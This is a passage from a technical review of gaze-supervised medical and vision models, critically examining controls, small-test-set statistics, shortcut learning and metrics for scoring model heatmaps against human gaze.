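| Hand-drawn lesion outlines | Network and training method | Gaze adds nothing beyond the lesion's position |
| Equal numbers of trained parameters and images | Amount of training | More training produced the gain |
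| Several random seeds | Everything except chance events in training | One lucky run produced the gain |
| An outside cohort (images from other hospitals) | The finished model | The gain is specific to one hospital's images |

Gaze from a different image is a stricter control than a random mask because it preserves the patterns of real gaze. On chest X-rays it also still covers much of the same anatomy, since radiologists look at the lungs and heart in nearly every image. If swapping gaze maps between patients makes no difference, the model may have learned from the maps where the lungs are, but nothing about the individual patient.

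*XGLASS* (2026) gives an example of such a broad effect. Its model ranks the slices of a CT scan using maps of where radiologists looked on chest X-rays for a given disease. The maps raised AUC from 0.768 to 0.781 and the score for placing a relevant slice among the first ten from 0.468 to 0.563. When the researchers shifted the maps at random by up to 16 pixels during testing, these scores were still 0.778 and 0.528. Adding noise or flipping the maps from left to right also had little effect. A flip is a mild test because the two lungs are roughly mirror images, but the results suggest that gaze served mainly as a rough guide to anatomy. Records of where findings usually occur in CT scans might be a better guide, since they reached an AUC of 0.734 when used alone, compared with 0.638 for the gaze maps alone.

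Some of the experiments described earlier pass one of these tests. Sarch and colleagues' model did worse with fixations from other trials, and Ma and colleagues found no gain on mammograms when Grad-CAM chose the same number of patches. Central maps also made the robots in *GazeAct* perform worse. But in Atari games without a misleading marker, hiding objects at random helped as much as gaze did.

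Comparing gaze with hand-drawn outlines also shows how well gaze can replace them. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues made this comparison in *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, using the same network and five seeds for each kind of annotation. The gaze-trained model located abnormalities about as well as one trained with hand-drawn ellipses for only 15% of the annotated images.

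This benefit depended on using the dictation to select fixations for each finding. Without this selection, the overlap between the model's heatmap and the ellipses fell by 24%, to about the level reached with no location labels.

Outlines of normal anatomy are another useful control. In *FG-CXR* (2024), a model that writes chest X-ray reports did better when it learned from gaze than when it learned from such outlines. The gaze maps therefore seem to have contained more than the positions of the organs.

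Altering the test images is a poor substitute for testing on an outside cohort. In *GazeGNN*, adding random noise to the test data lowered the graph network's accuracy by 2.78%, compared with 13.79% for a model trained with a heatmap penalty. But the graph network received a radiologist's gaze for every test image, and noise does not reproduce the differences between hospitals. The comparison also did not include a graph network without gaze, so the network's design, rather than gaze, could explain its robustness.

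### A lead of two X-rays

The published comparisons on EGD, the collection read by one radiologist, show how little a small test set can settle. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, divide its 1,083 images into 976 for training and 107 for testing. They trained several standard networks without gaze and listed the results beside published ones for gaze-trained models. Every accuracy in their list is a whole number of images out of 107, as are the accuracies in *GazeGNN*. The main results are easier to judge as counts:

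| Model | Use of gaze | Correct out of 107 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GazeGNN | Training and testing | 89 | 83.18% |
| ViT-Base, a transformer | None | 87 | 81.31% |
| GazeGNN with gaze removed | None | 86 | 80.37% |
| GazeMTL, the method of Saab's team | Training only | 84 | 78.50% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 84 | 78.50% |

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 84 correct answers out of 107, it is √(0.785 × 0.215/107), or 4.0 percentage points. For 89 correct answers it is 3.6 points, so GazeGNN's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 90%.

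Comparing two models on the same images gives a more sensitive test, because it counts only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If two equally good models differ on k such images, the chance that the same model is right on all of them is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. At best, GazeGNN was right on two images that the transformer got wrong, and the reverse never happened. If two equally good models differed on two images, the same model would be right on both half the time.

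GazeGNN and its gaze-free version differ by three images, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. The five-image lead over GazeMTL could not reach significance either, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.06. To get below 0.05, a model needs a lead of at least six images, with no images that only the other model got right. Researchers would need about 1,500 test images for each model to distinguish a gain of 2.8 points from chance, or fewer if both models were tested on the same images.

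GazeGNN's published score also benefited from how its developers chose the final model. During training, they saved the version that did best on the test images, which favours a version that happens to suit those images. In *FixationFormer*, Beckmann and Risse (2026) retrained GazeGNN five times and used separate validation images to choose when to stop. Its average accuracy was 71.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points between runs. They attribute the difference from the published score to the changed training procedure, though some of it may come from having fewer training images, since they took the validation images out of the training set. The standard deviation between runs is almost twice the 2.8 points that gaze had appeared to add.

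### GazeRIB

Kittisut and colleagues avoided both problems by using a large test set and many training runs. They trained models on the 80 X-rays that eight readers had viewed, to grade lung disease from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). The test images came from a collection of 2,897 X-rays of other patients. For each of ten random seeds, they used about a fifth of this collection to decide when to stop training and tested on the rest.

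They compared 13 arrangements: no gaze, each of the eight readers alone, and four panels of readers. With seven networks and ten seeds, this gave 910 models. The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four grades, which was 31.2% without gaze. They also tested the finished models on two outside cohorts, where the task was to distinguish normal from abnormal images. The changes, in percentage points, were:

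| Source of gaze | Masked training images | Macro F1 | AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | 680–720 | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists and one resident | 3,541 | +5.33 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight readers | 5,685 | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

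The macro F1 gains were significant for all four panels but not for any single reader. On SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, a collection of 6,054 COVID-era examinations, every panel improved AUC significantly. On the 1,938 MIMIC-Eye images, no panel made a significant difference, and single readers made the models slightly but significantly worse.

The effect of gaze varied widely between networks. With all eight readers, macro F1 rose from 32.5% to 47.2% for ResNet-18 and by between 8 and 14 points for the other four convolutional networks. For the ViT, a transformer, it fell from 24.5% to 17.1%. Swin, also a transformer, was the best network without gaze. Its average stayed at 38% with gaze, but the standard deviation between its runs grew from 5.6 to 18.9 points, so some Swin models must have done far worse with gaze than without it.

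The improvement is hard to credit to gaze, mainly because the baseline model got less training. Kittisut and colleagues trained only the baseline's final layers, on the 80 original X-rays. For the gaze model, they trained the whole network on masked copies before training the final layers in the same way. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of gaze from the effect of the extra training.

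Training the whole network can improve accuracy considerably, even without gaze. Stefani and colleagues' transformer classified 87 of the 107 chest X-rays correctly when they trained all of it, and 79 when they froze almost all of it. Full training also raised its accuracy from 83.7% to 87.6% on bird species and from 70.2% to 97.9% on facial expressions. These networks had at least 976 training images, whereas Kittisut and colleagues had 80 and froze their baseline because a network trained in full on so few may memorise them. Freezing is sensible for a working classifier, but the gaze-trained networks learned from the same 80 patients, so the comparison still needed a fully trained network without gaze.

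The amount of training also differed. With batches of 32, one pass through 80 X-rays updates the network three times, while one pass through 5,685 masked copies updates it 178 times. The stopping rule monitored six passes at a time in either case, so it allowed far more updates in the gaze arrangements.

None of the 13 arrangements used random, shuffled or central masks. The most useful missing control would give each X-ray the masks that readers had produced for other X-rays, while keeping the number of copies, the hidden area and the training of the whole network the same. If macro F1 still rose by seven points, the improvement would come from the extra training on partly hidden images, not from where readers had looked in each one.

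Comparisons between the gaze arrangements are fairer, because every arrangement trained the whole network. Single readers produced only a small gain, so full training on about 700 masked images was not enough to produce the panels' results. Kittisut and colleagues also argue that the number of images can't fully explain the improvement, since the five radiologists supplied 68% more images than the three residents but produced a slightly smaller gain. However, the largest improvement came between one reader and three, where the number of images tripled, and more images may help less beyond that point. Comparing 700 masked images drawn from all eight readers with 700 from one reader would test whether the variety of readers matters when the number of images is the same.

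The ten seeds and two outside cohorts don't solve these problems. All the models learned from the same 80 X-rays, so repeating the training with different seeds doesn't test whether another 80 would give similar results. The gain on SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA shows that the whole procedure helped beyond one health system, but the procedure includes the extra training as well as the gaze. The outside cohorts were more informative about individual readers. The radiologist whose gaze produced the largest single-reader gain in macro F1, 3.81 points, ranked last of the eight on both, with AUC changes of −1.55 and −2.37 points.

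### Better generalisation without better heatmaps

Even with all these controls, a gain would not show that gaze worked by making the model rely on the right regions. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the link between where a model relies on its input and how well it performs, using masks of relevant regions instead of gaze. They built training sets with a strong shortcut and reversed it in the test sets.

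In one task, the model had to detect an enlarged heart. Ninety per cent of the healthy training images came from one hospital collection, while most images of enlarged hearts came from another. The mask was a plain circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray, where the collections visibly differed. In the other task, the model had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes around the diseased areas.

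The team compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks. "Masked" training scrambled the pixels outside the mask. ActDiff penalised differences between the network's features for the original image and for the scrambled one. The adversarial method trained a second network to tell the two sets of features apart, while the main network learned to make them indistinguishable. GradMask and RRR penalised the model when changes outside the mask would affect its output.

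To see which regions mattered, Viviano and colleagues blanked out squares of each test image and recorded the change in output. "Overlap" is the area shared by the most influential regions and the mask, divided by the area that either covers. The results are averages over ten seeds:

| Training | Enlarged heart, AUC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
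| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The ordinary pneumonia model did far worse than chance because its shortcut now indicated the wrong answer. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, close to the 0.76 that ordinary training reached on data without the shortcut, but the overlap with the diseased areas halved. For enlarged hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, while masked training raised AUC the most but slightly reduced overlap.

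The two measures did improve together on artificial images, where the model had to count crosses and the shortcut was a small box in a corner, well away from the crosses. In real X-rays, differences between hospitals or beam directions can affect the whole image, including the part inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues also point out that filters learned inside a mask can respond to similar patterns outside it once the model receives whole images. The same could happen in GazeRIB, whose models also switch from masked to whole images.

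These experiments used small datasets and extreme shortcuts. The team also tuned each method on validation images with the same reversed shortcut as the test images, which a developer preparing a model for an unknown hospital could not do. The results are therefore better evidence that a model's heatmaps may not reflect how well it generalises than of how often this happens.

The same separation could occur with gaze. Gaze supervision guides where a model looks, but a scanner's characteristic texture or brightness is also present in the lungs, where radiologists look. A heatmap that has moved towards the gaze maps therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will do well at a new hospital, and a gaze-trained model that does well there may still have a heatmap far from the gaze maps.

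On Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia data without a shortcut, masked training lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, and none of the five methods improved it. When the training and test images come from the same hospital, a shortcut usually works equally well in both, so removing it should not raise accuracy and may lower it. Most of the reported gains from gaze in radiology come from such same-hospital tests, so they are more likely to come from less memorisation or better features than from the removal of a shortcut.

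## Scoring a model's heatmap against human gaze

If a model was trained on gaze data, high agreement with human gaze may only show that the training worked. Agreement is more informative when the model has never received gaze data. Even then, the score depends on how researchers make the heatmap, which formula they use and what they compare the result with.

### The procedure

1. Keep gaze out of training. Nobody should use gaze agreement to choose the model's settings either.
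2. Choose the heatmap before calculating any scores. The choice covers the method, the layer or attention head, and the output that the heatmap explains.
3. Bring the heatmap and the gaze map to the same resolution and scale.
4. Score every image separately, then report the average and the spread.
5. Score two reference maps in the same way. Another person's gaze map gives the human ceiling, and a map that always marks the middle of the image gives the centre baseline.

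For the third step, Stefani and colleagues enlarge the heatmap to the size of the image, set negative values to zero, rescale the values to range from zero to one, and divide by the total so that they add up to one. They treat the gaze map the same way. Because enlarging adds no detail, their transformer maps, which come from a 28 by 28 grid, can show finer differences than their Grad-CAM maps, which come from a 14 by 14 grid, regardless of which parts of the image the network used.

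Rescaling can also change the result because it subtracts the lowest value. A nearly flat map of four patches, (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24), becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). The effect is smaller on large maps whose lowest value is already close to zero, but auditors still have to specify this step so that others can reproduce their scores.

### What the scores measure

Let S be the heatmap and G the gaze map, both written as shares that add up to one. Pearson correlation measures whether they rise and fall together:

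r = Σⱼ (Sⱼ − S̄)(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / √(Σⱼ (Sⱼ − S̄)² × Σⱼ (Gⱼ − Ḡ)²)

S̄ and Ḡ are the maps' average values. The result runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated maps. Contrast doesn't affect it, so a faint pattern scores as well as a strong one with the same shape. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the values, so only their order matters.

The KL divergence, familiar from the training penalties, compares the shares themselves, so it becomes very large when the heatmap is close to zero somewhere people looked. Jensen–Shannon similarity avoids this by comparing each map with their average, M = (G + S)/2:

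JS = 1 − ½ KL(G‖M) − ½ KL(S‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, JS is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. It can be high for any two widely spread maps, even if their brighter areas don't coincide.

Two other common scores use the fixation points directly, so they don't depend on how researchers smooth the gaze map. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the average height of the heatmap at the N fixated points xᵢ, measured in standard deviations σ above the heatmap's mean μ:

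NSS = (1/N) Σᵢ (S(xᵢ) − μ)/σ

AUC is the probability that the heatmap is higher at a fixated point than at a point chosen at random, so it depends only on how the heatmap ranks points. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) found in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that faint false positives hardly lower AUC but do lower NSS and correlation. None of these scores measures distance, so a sharp peak just outside the fixated area may score no better than one on the far side of the image.

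The scores can disagree completely. The table compares four heatmaps with the gaze map (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), without any rescaling:

| Heatmap | Pearson correlation | KL divergence (nats, lower is better) | JS similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Nearly flat, highest on the right patch (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Nearly flat, lowest on the right patch (0.22, 0.26, 0.26, 0.26) | −1.00 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
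| Strong peak on a wrong patch (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.33 | 1.17 | 0.63 |

The third heatmap gives the least weight to the patch people viewed most, and its correlation is the lowest possible. Its JS similarity is still 0.83 because the heatmap is nearly flat, and a nearly flat map overlaps considerably with almost any other map.

### The centre baseline

People look near the middle of most pictures, partly because photographers put their subjects there. Bylinskii and colleagues measured how far this habit alone can raise a score, using 300 photographs that 39 people had viewed freely:

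| Map | Correlation | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit with unlimited viewers | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0 |
| One viewer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 6.19 |
| Centre of the image | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| Gaze map from another photograph | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 6.12 |
| Equal weight everywhere | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.09 |

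The centre map scores almost as well as a real viewer on AUC. The real viewer scores much worse than a blank map on KL divergence, because one person's gaze map is close to zero in many places where other people looked.

Shuffled AUC corrects for people's tendency to look at the centre of an image by taking its comparison points from fixations on other images, which also cluster there. A centre map then scores about 0.5, the level of chance. However, a heatmap also loses credit for marking the centre when the evidence is there.

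*Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) shows that correcting for centre bias can reverse a ranking. Sirotkina tested six gaze-prediction models against webcam recordings of 2,993 US adults viewing news images at home. A centre map had an AUC of 0.715, while the best model reached 0.692. With shuffled AUC, the centre map fell to 0.502 and the four deep networks scored between 0.534 and 0.543, close to the 0.547 of a map made from other viewers' gaze. On a laboratory collection, the best network beat the centre map even without the correction, by 0.905 to 0.828. The baseline therefore has to come from the same images and viewers as the audit.

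Centre bias also affects scanpath scores. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) reports that always fixating the centre of small object photographs produces high scores on standard measures of scanpath similarity. After correction for this bias, the most accurate model did not have the most human-like scanpaths.

Chest X-rays need a more demanding baseline than the image centre, because the lungs are in nearly the same place on every image. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used 91 X-rays that all five REFLACX radiologists had read. The correlation between one radiologist's gaze map and the combined map of the other four averaged 0.632. A plain shape covering the lungs and the space between them reached 0.637, so a heatmap could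 score as well as a radiologist without containing any information about the patient's condition.

The best Grad-CAM maps reached only 0.437, which came from averaging the maps for all 14 labels. Averaging only the maps for labels that the model predicted to be present gave 0.252. The wider average may have matched gaze better because radiologists also check for abnormalities that turn out to be absent.

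To correct for anatomy, the team aligned the lungs across all the X-rays, averaged the gaze maps, and subtracted each heatmap's correlation with that average from its score. The lung shape's score fell to −0.187, the radiologists' to 0.028 and the best Grad-CAM maps' to 0.029. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that such heatmaps can match a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does. But a random map would score about zero, so the radiologists barely agreed with each other after the correction, and a heatmap could equal them with almost no agreement. With shuffled AUC, the radiologists still scored higher, at 0.558 against 0.529.

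### The human ceiling

The ceiling is an estimate, and the method of estimating it can make it too low. *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) reports that the best gaze-predicting models now match or exceed the usual ceilings on several benchmarks. A true ceiling is the score of the best possible prediction, so any ceiling that a model exceeds must be too low.

Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by smoothing the fixations of about 15 people by the same width everywhere and using the map to predict the gaze of someone they left out. Agrawal and colleagues instead made the smoothing narrower where fixations cluster and wider where they are sparse. They also mixed in a centre map, a uniform map and the predictions of a gaze model. These changes raised the ceiling, measured by log-likelihood, by 5 to 15% on the median image, depending on the dataset, and by more than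 25% on the images they affected most. Because the new ceiling includes a model's predictions, it no longer measures only how well people predict one another.

With AUC and NSS, changing the smoothing width of the human gaze map changes the ceiling but does not change the models' scores. With correlation and KL divergence, the smoothed map is also the target, so a different width changes every model's score and may change how the models rank.

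### Chest X-rays: two scores that disagree

Stefani and colleagues trained classifiers on bird species, facial expressions and the chest X-rays in EGD without using gaze, then audited them. They used ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base and Vision Mamba, which processes the image patches in sequence and carries a running summary from one to the next.

They made three kinds of heatmap for ResNet-50. Besides Grad-CAM, they used Ablation-CAM, which switches off each feature map in turn and records how far the class score falls, and Score-CAM, which masks the image with each feature map and records the resulting score. For the other networks they used versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts with the output score and divides it among the parts of the network, layer by layer, back to the image. The averages for the 107 test X-rays were:

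| Network | Heatmap method | JS similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | Ablation-CAM | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| ViT-Base, fully trained | Relevance propagation | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ViT-Base, mostly frozen | Relevance propagation | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Vision Mamba | Relevance propagation | 0.82 | −0.01 |

The three ResNet-50 rows are for one network making the same predictions. Changing only the heatmap method more than doubled the correlation, from 0.15 to 0.35. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard errors are about 0.03 and 0.02. Score-CAM isn't always the closest to gaze, since its correlation on birds was 0.69, compared with 0.74 for Grad-CAM. An auditor who tried several methods and reported the best score could make a network look much more human-like than if they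 had chosen the method in advance.

Vision Mamba, the least accurate of the networks, had the highest JS similarity, 0.82, but a correlation of −0.01. Stefani and colleagues interpret this as a heatmap that marks the right region with the wrong intensities. That is hard to accept, because two maps that favoured the same limited region over the rest of the image would correlate positively. The two scores are easier to reconcile if both maps spread most of their weight across nearly the whole X-ray. A heatmap with a few bright points on a broad, faint background could produce these scores and still look sharply focused to a viewer.

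The Vision Mamba scores were also unstable. JS similarity was 0.74 on the training images and 0.82 on the test images, a larger shift than for any other network. Stefani and colleagues suspect numerical problems in the heatmap method.

Freezing most of ViT-Base during training raised JS similarity from 0.48 to 0.65, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 73.8%. Stefani and colleagues suggest that freezing could make explanations of medical images more stable and meaningful. But the correlation also fell, from 0.16 to −0.04, so the frozen network's heatmaps may just have been more spread out. On birds and faces, freezing lowered both JS similarity and correlation.

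The audit includes neither a human ceiling nor a centre baseline. EGD has only one reader, so a ceiling can't be calculated from it, but a centre map or lung outline would have been easy to score. Without such a baseline, even the high correlations on photographs are difficult to interpret. On faces, Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50 had a correlation of 0.68 with gaze. Yet people looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while the heatmaps were brightest around the mouth and cheeks. Two maps that are bright near the middle of a face and dark at the edges of the picture can correlate well even if they emphasise different features.

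### Captions: measuring against a ceiling

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) used both reference values. The study recorded 49 people viewing 200 photographs that each contained at least one person. In the attention task, 27 of them said what someone in the picture was paying attention to, while the other 22 described the whole scene in the description task.

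The team trained four captioning models on the same data with the same settings. Each model combined an image network with a text network. The image network was either convolutional (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), and the text network was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from word to word. The heatmaps were the text network's attention weights over 196 image patches, averaged over the words of the caption.

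Christian and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each heatmap and each participant's own gaze map. In the attention task, the CNN with an LSTM scored highest, at 0.243. The average correlation between two participants was 0.272, which served as the ceiling. Before averaging and dividing, the team applied the Fisher transform, which stretches the scale as correlations approach 1:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

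The transform changes a correlation of 0.243 to 0.248 and one of 0.272 to 0.279. The ratio of the transformed values is 88.9%, and rounding can explain the difference from the published 88.8%. The transform matters little here, since dividing the original correlations gives 89.3%, but it matters more for strong correlations. A model with a correlation of 0.8 and a ceiling of 0.9 would score 89% without the transform and 75% with it.

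A score of 88.8% doesn't mean that the model captured almost everything predictable about where people looked. The ceiling shows how well one person's gaze map predicts another's, and both maps rest on a limited number of fixations. An average over many people would be a better predictor. If every pair of participants agreed equally well, the average map of n people would correlate with another person's map at about

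r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.272 and n = 26, the result is 0.50. Measured against that ceiling, the same model would reach only about 45%.

The table gives each map's agreement as a percentage of the published ceiling. The last two columns use a partial correlation, which removes whatever a centre map could predict, for both the models and the ceiling:

| Map | Attention task | Description task | Attention task, centre removed | Description task, centre removed |
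|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT with LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| CNN with transformer | 74% | 61% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT with transformer | 57% | 48% | 52% | 36% |
| Centre map | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Outlines of the people shown | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

The centre map was the average gaze map for the other 199 photographs, so it contained no information about the photograph being scored. It still beat all four models in the description task. In the attention task, marking the people in the picture worked better than any of the models. With the centre removed, all four models still agreed with gaze more than chance would predict, so their heatmaps contained some information about the individual photographs.

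### Why the most diffuse maps scored best

The LSTM models had the highest agreement with human gaze and also the flattest heatmaps. Their attention was spread about as widely as if they had divided it equally among 195 of the 196 patches. The equivalent figure was 91 to 148 patches for the transformer models and 18 to 26 for people.

Rank correlation doesn't penalise flatness, so a heatmap whose values differ only in the fourth decimal place gets a perfect score if their order is right. Christian and colleagues also point out that people explore a new picture before deciding what to say about it, whereas a model processes every patch at once. A diffuse heatmap covers more of the places people look at while exploring.

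The scoring formula only partly explains why the LSTM models scored higher, because they also did better than the matching transformer models on five other scores, including Pearson correlation, NSS and shuffled AUC. Blurring each heatmap by the amount that suited it best raised all the scores but didn't change the order of the models. The diffuse maps were therefore better at ranking places, but they were much less concentrated than human gaze. They also changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did.

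The CNN with an LSTM scored higher than the CNN with a transformer partly because its heatmaps were more similar to the centre map, with a correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.35. Removing the centre made the difference in the description task statistically insignificant, but the LSTM kept a significant lead in the other three comparisons. The text networks also differed in size, so their design may not be the only cause of the lead.

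### Choosing the head that best matches gaze

Each LSTM model produced one heatmap per caption, but each transformer model had 32 attention heads, so Christian and colleagues reported the head that agreed best with gaze. They chose it on four-fifths of the photographs and scored it on the rest, repeating this until every photograph had been in the test set. For both transformer models, they chose the same head every time. They estimated that choosing and scoring the head on the same photographs would have inflated any correlation by at most 0.003.

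This procedure guards against a lucky choice, but the score then measures how closely the most human-like of 32 heads follows gaze. It gives little information about the other 31 or about how much the chosen head contributes to the caption. The selection favoured the transformers, so it can't explain why the LSTM models beat them.

The issue is more serious for large models. Christian and colleagues applied the same selection to Molmo, a vision-language model with 784 heads, and its best head reached 94% of the ceiling in the description task. With the centre removed, it still reached 89%, well above the four smaller models. This is good evidence that one head in Molmo follows human gaze closely, but not that the whole model does. An auditor describing the whole model should fix a rule in advance, such as averaging all the heads, and report the best head separately.

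### What an audit should report

- Whether anyone used gaze to train the model or to choose its settings
- The heatmap method, layer, head and explained output, and whether the auditors chose them before seeing any scores
- The resolution, smoothing width and rescaling of both maps
- At least one correlation and one score that compares the maps' actual values, with the spread across images
- The number of viewers, their expertise and their task
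- The human ceiling, and whether it uses one person or an average of several to predict another
- The score of a centre map, or of an anatomical outline for medical images, on the same images

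## Where people and models look at different things

A low agreement score shows that a model's heatmap differs from a gaze map, but not why. Researchers have documented such differences in question answering, object recognition, visual search and radiology. Some of the differences come from the model, some from the people, and some from how researchers made the maps.

### Early question-answering models

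In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed online workers a blurred photograph, a question about it and the correct answer. The workers used a mouse to sharpen as few regions as they could while leaving enough detail for someone else to answer the question. A second group answered from the partly sharpened photographs and got 78.7% right, against 80.0% for people who saw the originals. The sharpened regions therefore contained nearly all the detail that people needed.

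The team compared these maps with the attention weights of two question-answering models, one of which produces three maps. They reduced every map to a 14 by 14 grid and calculated rank correlations:

| Map | Correlation with people's maps |
|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.25 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, three maps | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| Centre of the image | 0.46 |
| Program that predicts free viewing | 0.50 |
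| Another person | 0.62 |

The program in the fourth row never received the question, yet it matched people about twice as well as the models did. Much of its success came from centre bias, since its maps correlated at 0.88 with a centre map. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not correlate positively with the centre map, the program's score fell to −0.06 and the models' scores to between 0.04 and 0.11. The models now did better than the program but hardly matched people.

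The more accurate of the two models also matched people slightly better. The team suggested this might be a trend, but they could not test it with only two models.

### More accurate classifiers, less human-like maps

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 classifiers that recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It found the opposite trend among the more accurate classifiers. The human maps came mainly from ClickMe, the online successor to Clicktionary, in which a person reveals parts of an object to a neural network that tries to name it.

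For each classifier, the team mapped how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output. They divided the rank correlation between this map and the human map by 0.66, the agreement between two halves of the players. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%. ConvNext, the most accurate classifier (85.8%), scored only 22%, the same as BagNet33, whose accuracy was 63%. Only half of the classifiers scored higher than the average ClickMe map, which is the same for every photograph.

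People mostly chose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. The classifiers' maps included more of the surroundings.

In a second experiment, which did not rely on heatmaps, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people photographs in which between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels were visible against a scrambled background. The participants had just over half a second to decide whether each photograph contained an animal. The classifiers received the same images. Again, the most accurate classifiers were less similar to people, this time in how quickly their answers improved as more of the object became visible. This is stronger evidence of a real difference than the maps alone, although the scrambled backgrounds were unlike anything in ordinary training photographs.

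The team then reversed the trend with a training method called the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

L = L_class + λ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(S))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(H))⁺‖

S is the classifier's map and H the human one. Pᵢ reduces a map to the i-th of several resolutions, so that the two have to match in both outline and detail. The function z rescales a map to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, which limits the comparison to the more important regions. (The full loss also includes a standard penalty on large parameters.)

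With this penalty, the transformer ViT's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. EfficientNetB0 also matched people much better, but its accuracy hardly changed. The harmonised ViT also responded more like people to the partly hidden photographs. This result is more informative than the higher agreement because the penalty did not train the model for that test. The main experiments did not include human maps swapped between photographs, so it is unclear from them how much of the accuracy gain came from the locations people marked.

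According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), the gap has kept growing. The best match to ClickMe came from a ResNet-50 trained on images slightly altered to fool it. Its maps captured about half the variance in the human maps. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which the paper attributes to their use of background textures, overall image statistics and even labels.

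*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) also links networks' resistance to small image changes with more human-like explanations. Resistant networks may rely on features closer to those people use. But their outputs also change more smoothly from pixel to pixel, which could make their explanation maps look more human simply by reducing noise.

How the maps are calculated matters in newer work too. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies the ClickMe test to networks trained partly to classify images and partly to model what images look like. It could not use ordinary gradients, because one component of the network would have dominated the maps. A decline measured with one kind of map on ImageNet classifiers therefore may not hold for other designs, including vision-language models.

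### Right answers, wrong answers and distractors

The maps in these studies show what people considered useful. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead recorded where people looked. Twenty people wearing headsets with eye trackers read a question, viewed a photograph for three seconds and answered. They got 78% of the answers right. For 934 of the 1,422 questions, some people were right and others wrong, so the team could compare the two groups' gaze on the same photograph.

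The team knew which objects were relevant to each step needed to answer a question. They measured how high a gaze or attention map rose inside a box around those objects, in standard deviations above the map's average. For steps that involved identifying an object's property, such as its colour, people who answered correctly scored 4.17 and people who answered incorrectly scored 2.03.

Models that divided their attention among detected objects scored 3.04 to 3.24 on the same steps, while those that divided it among cells of a grid scored about 0.72. The models that Das and colleagues tested also used grids, which may partly explain why they matched people poorly.

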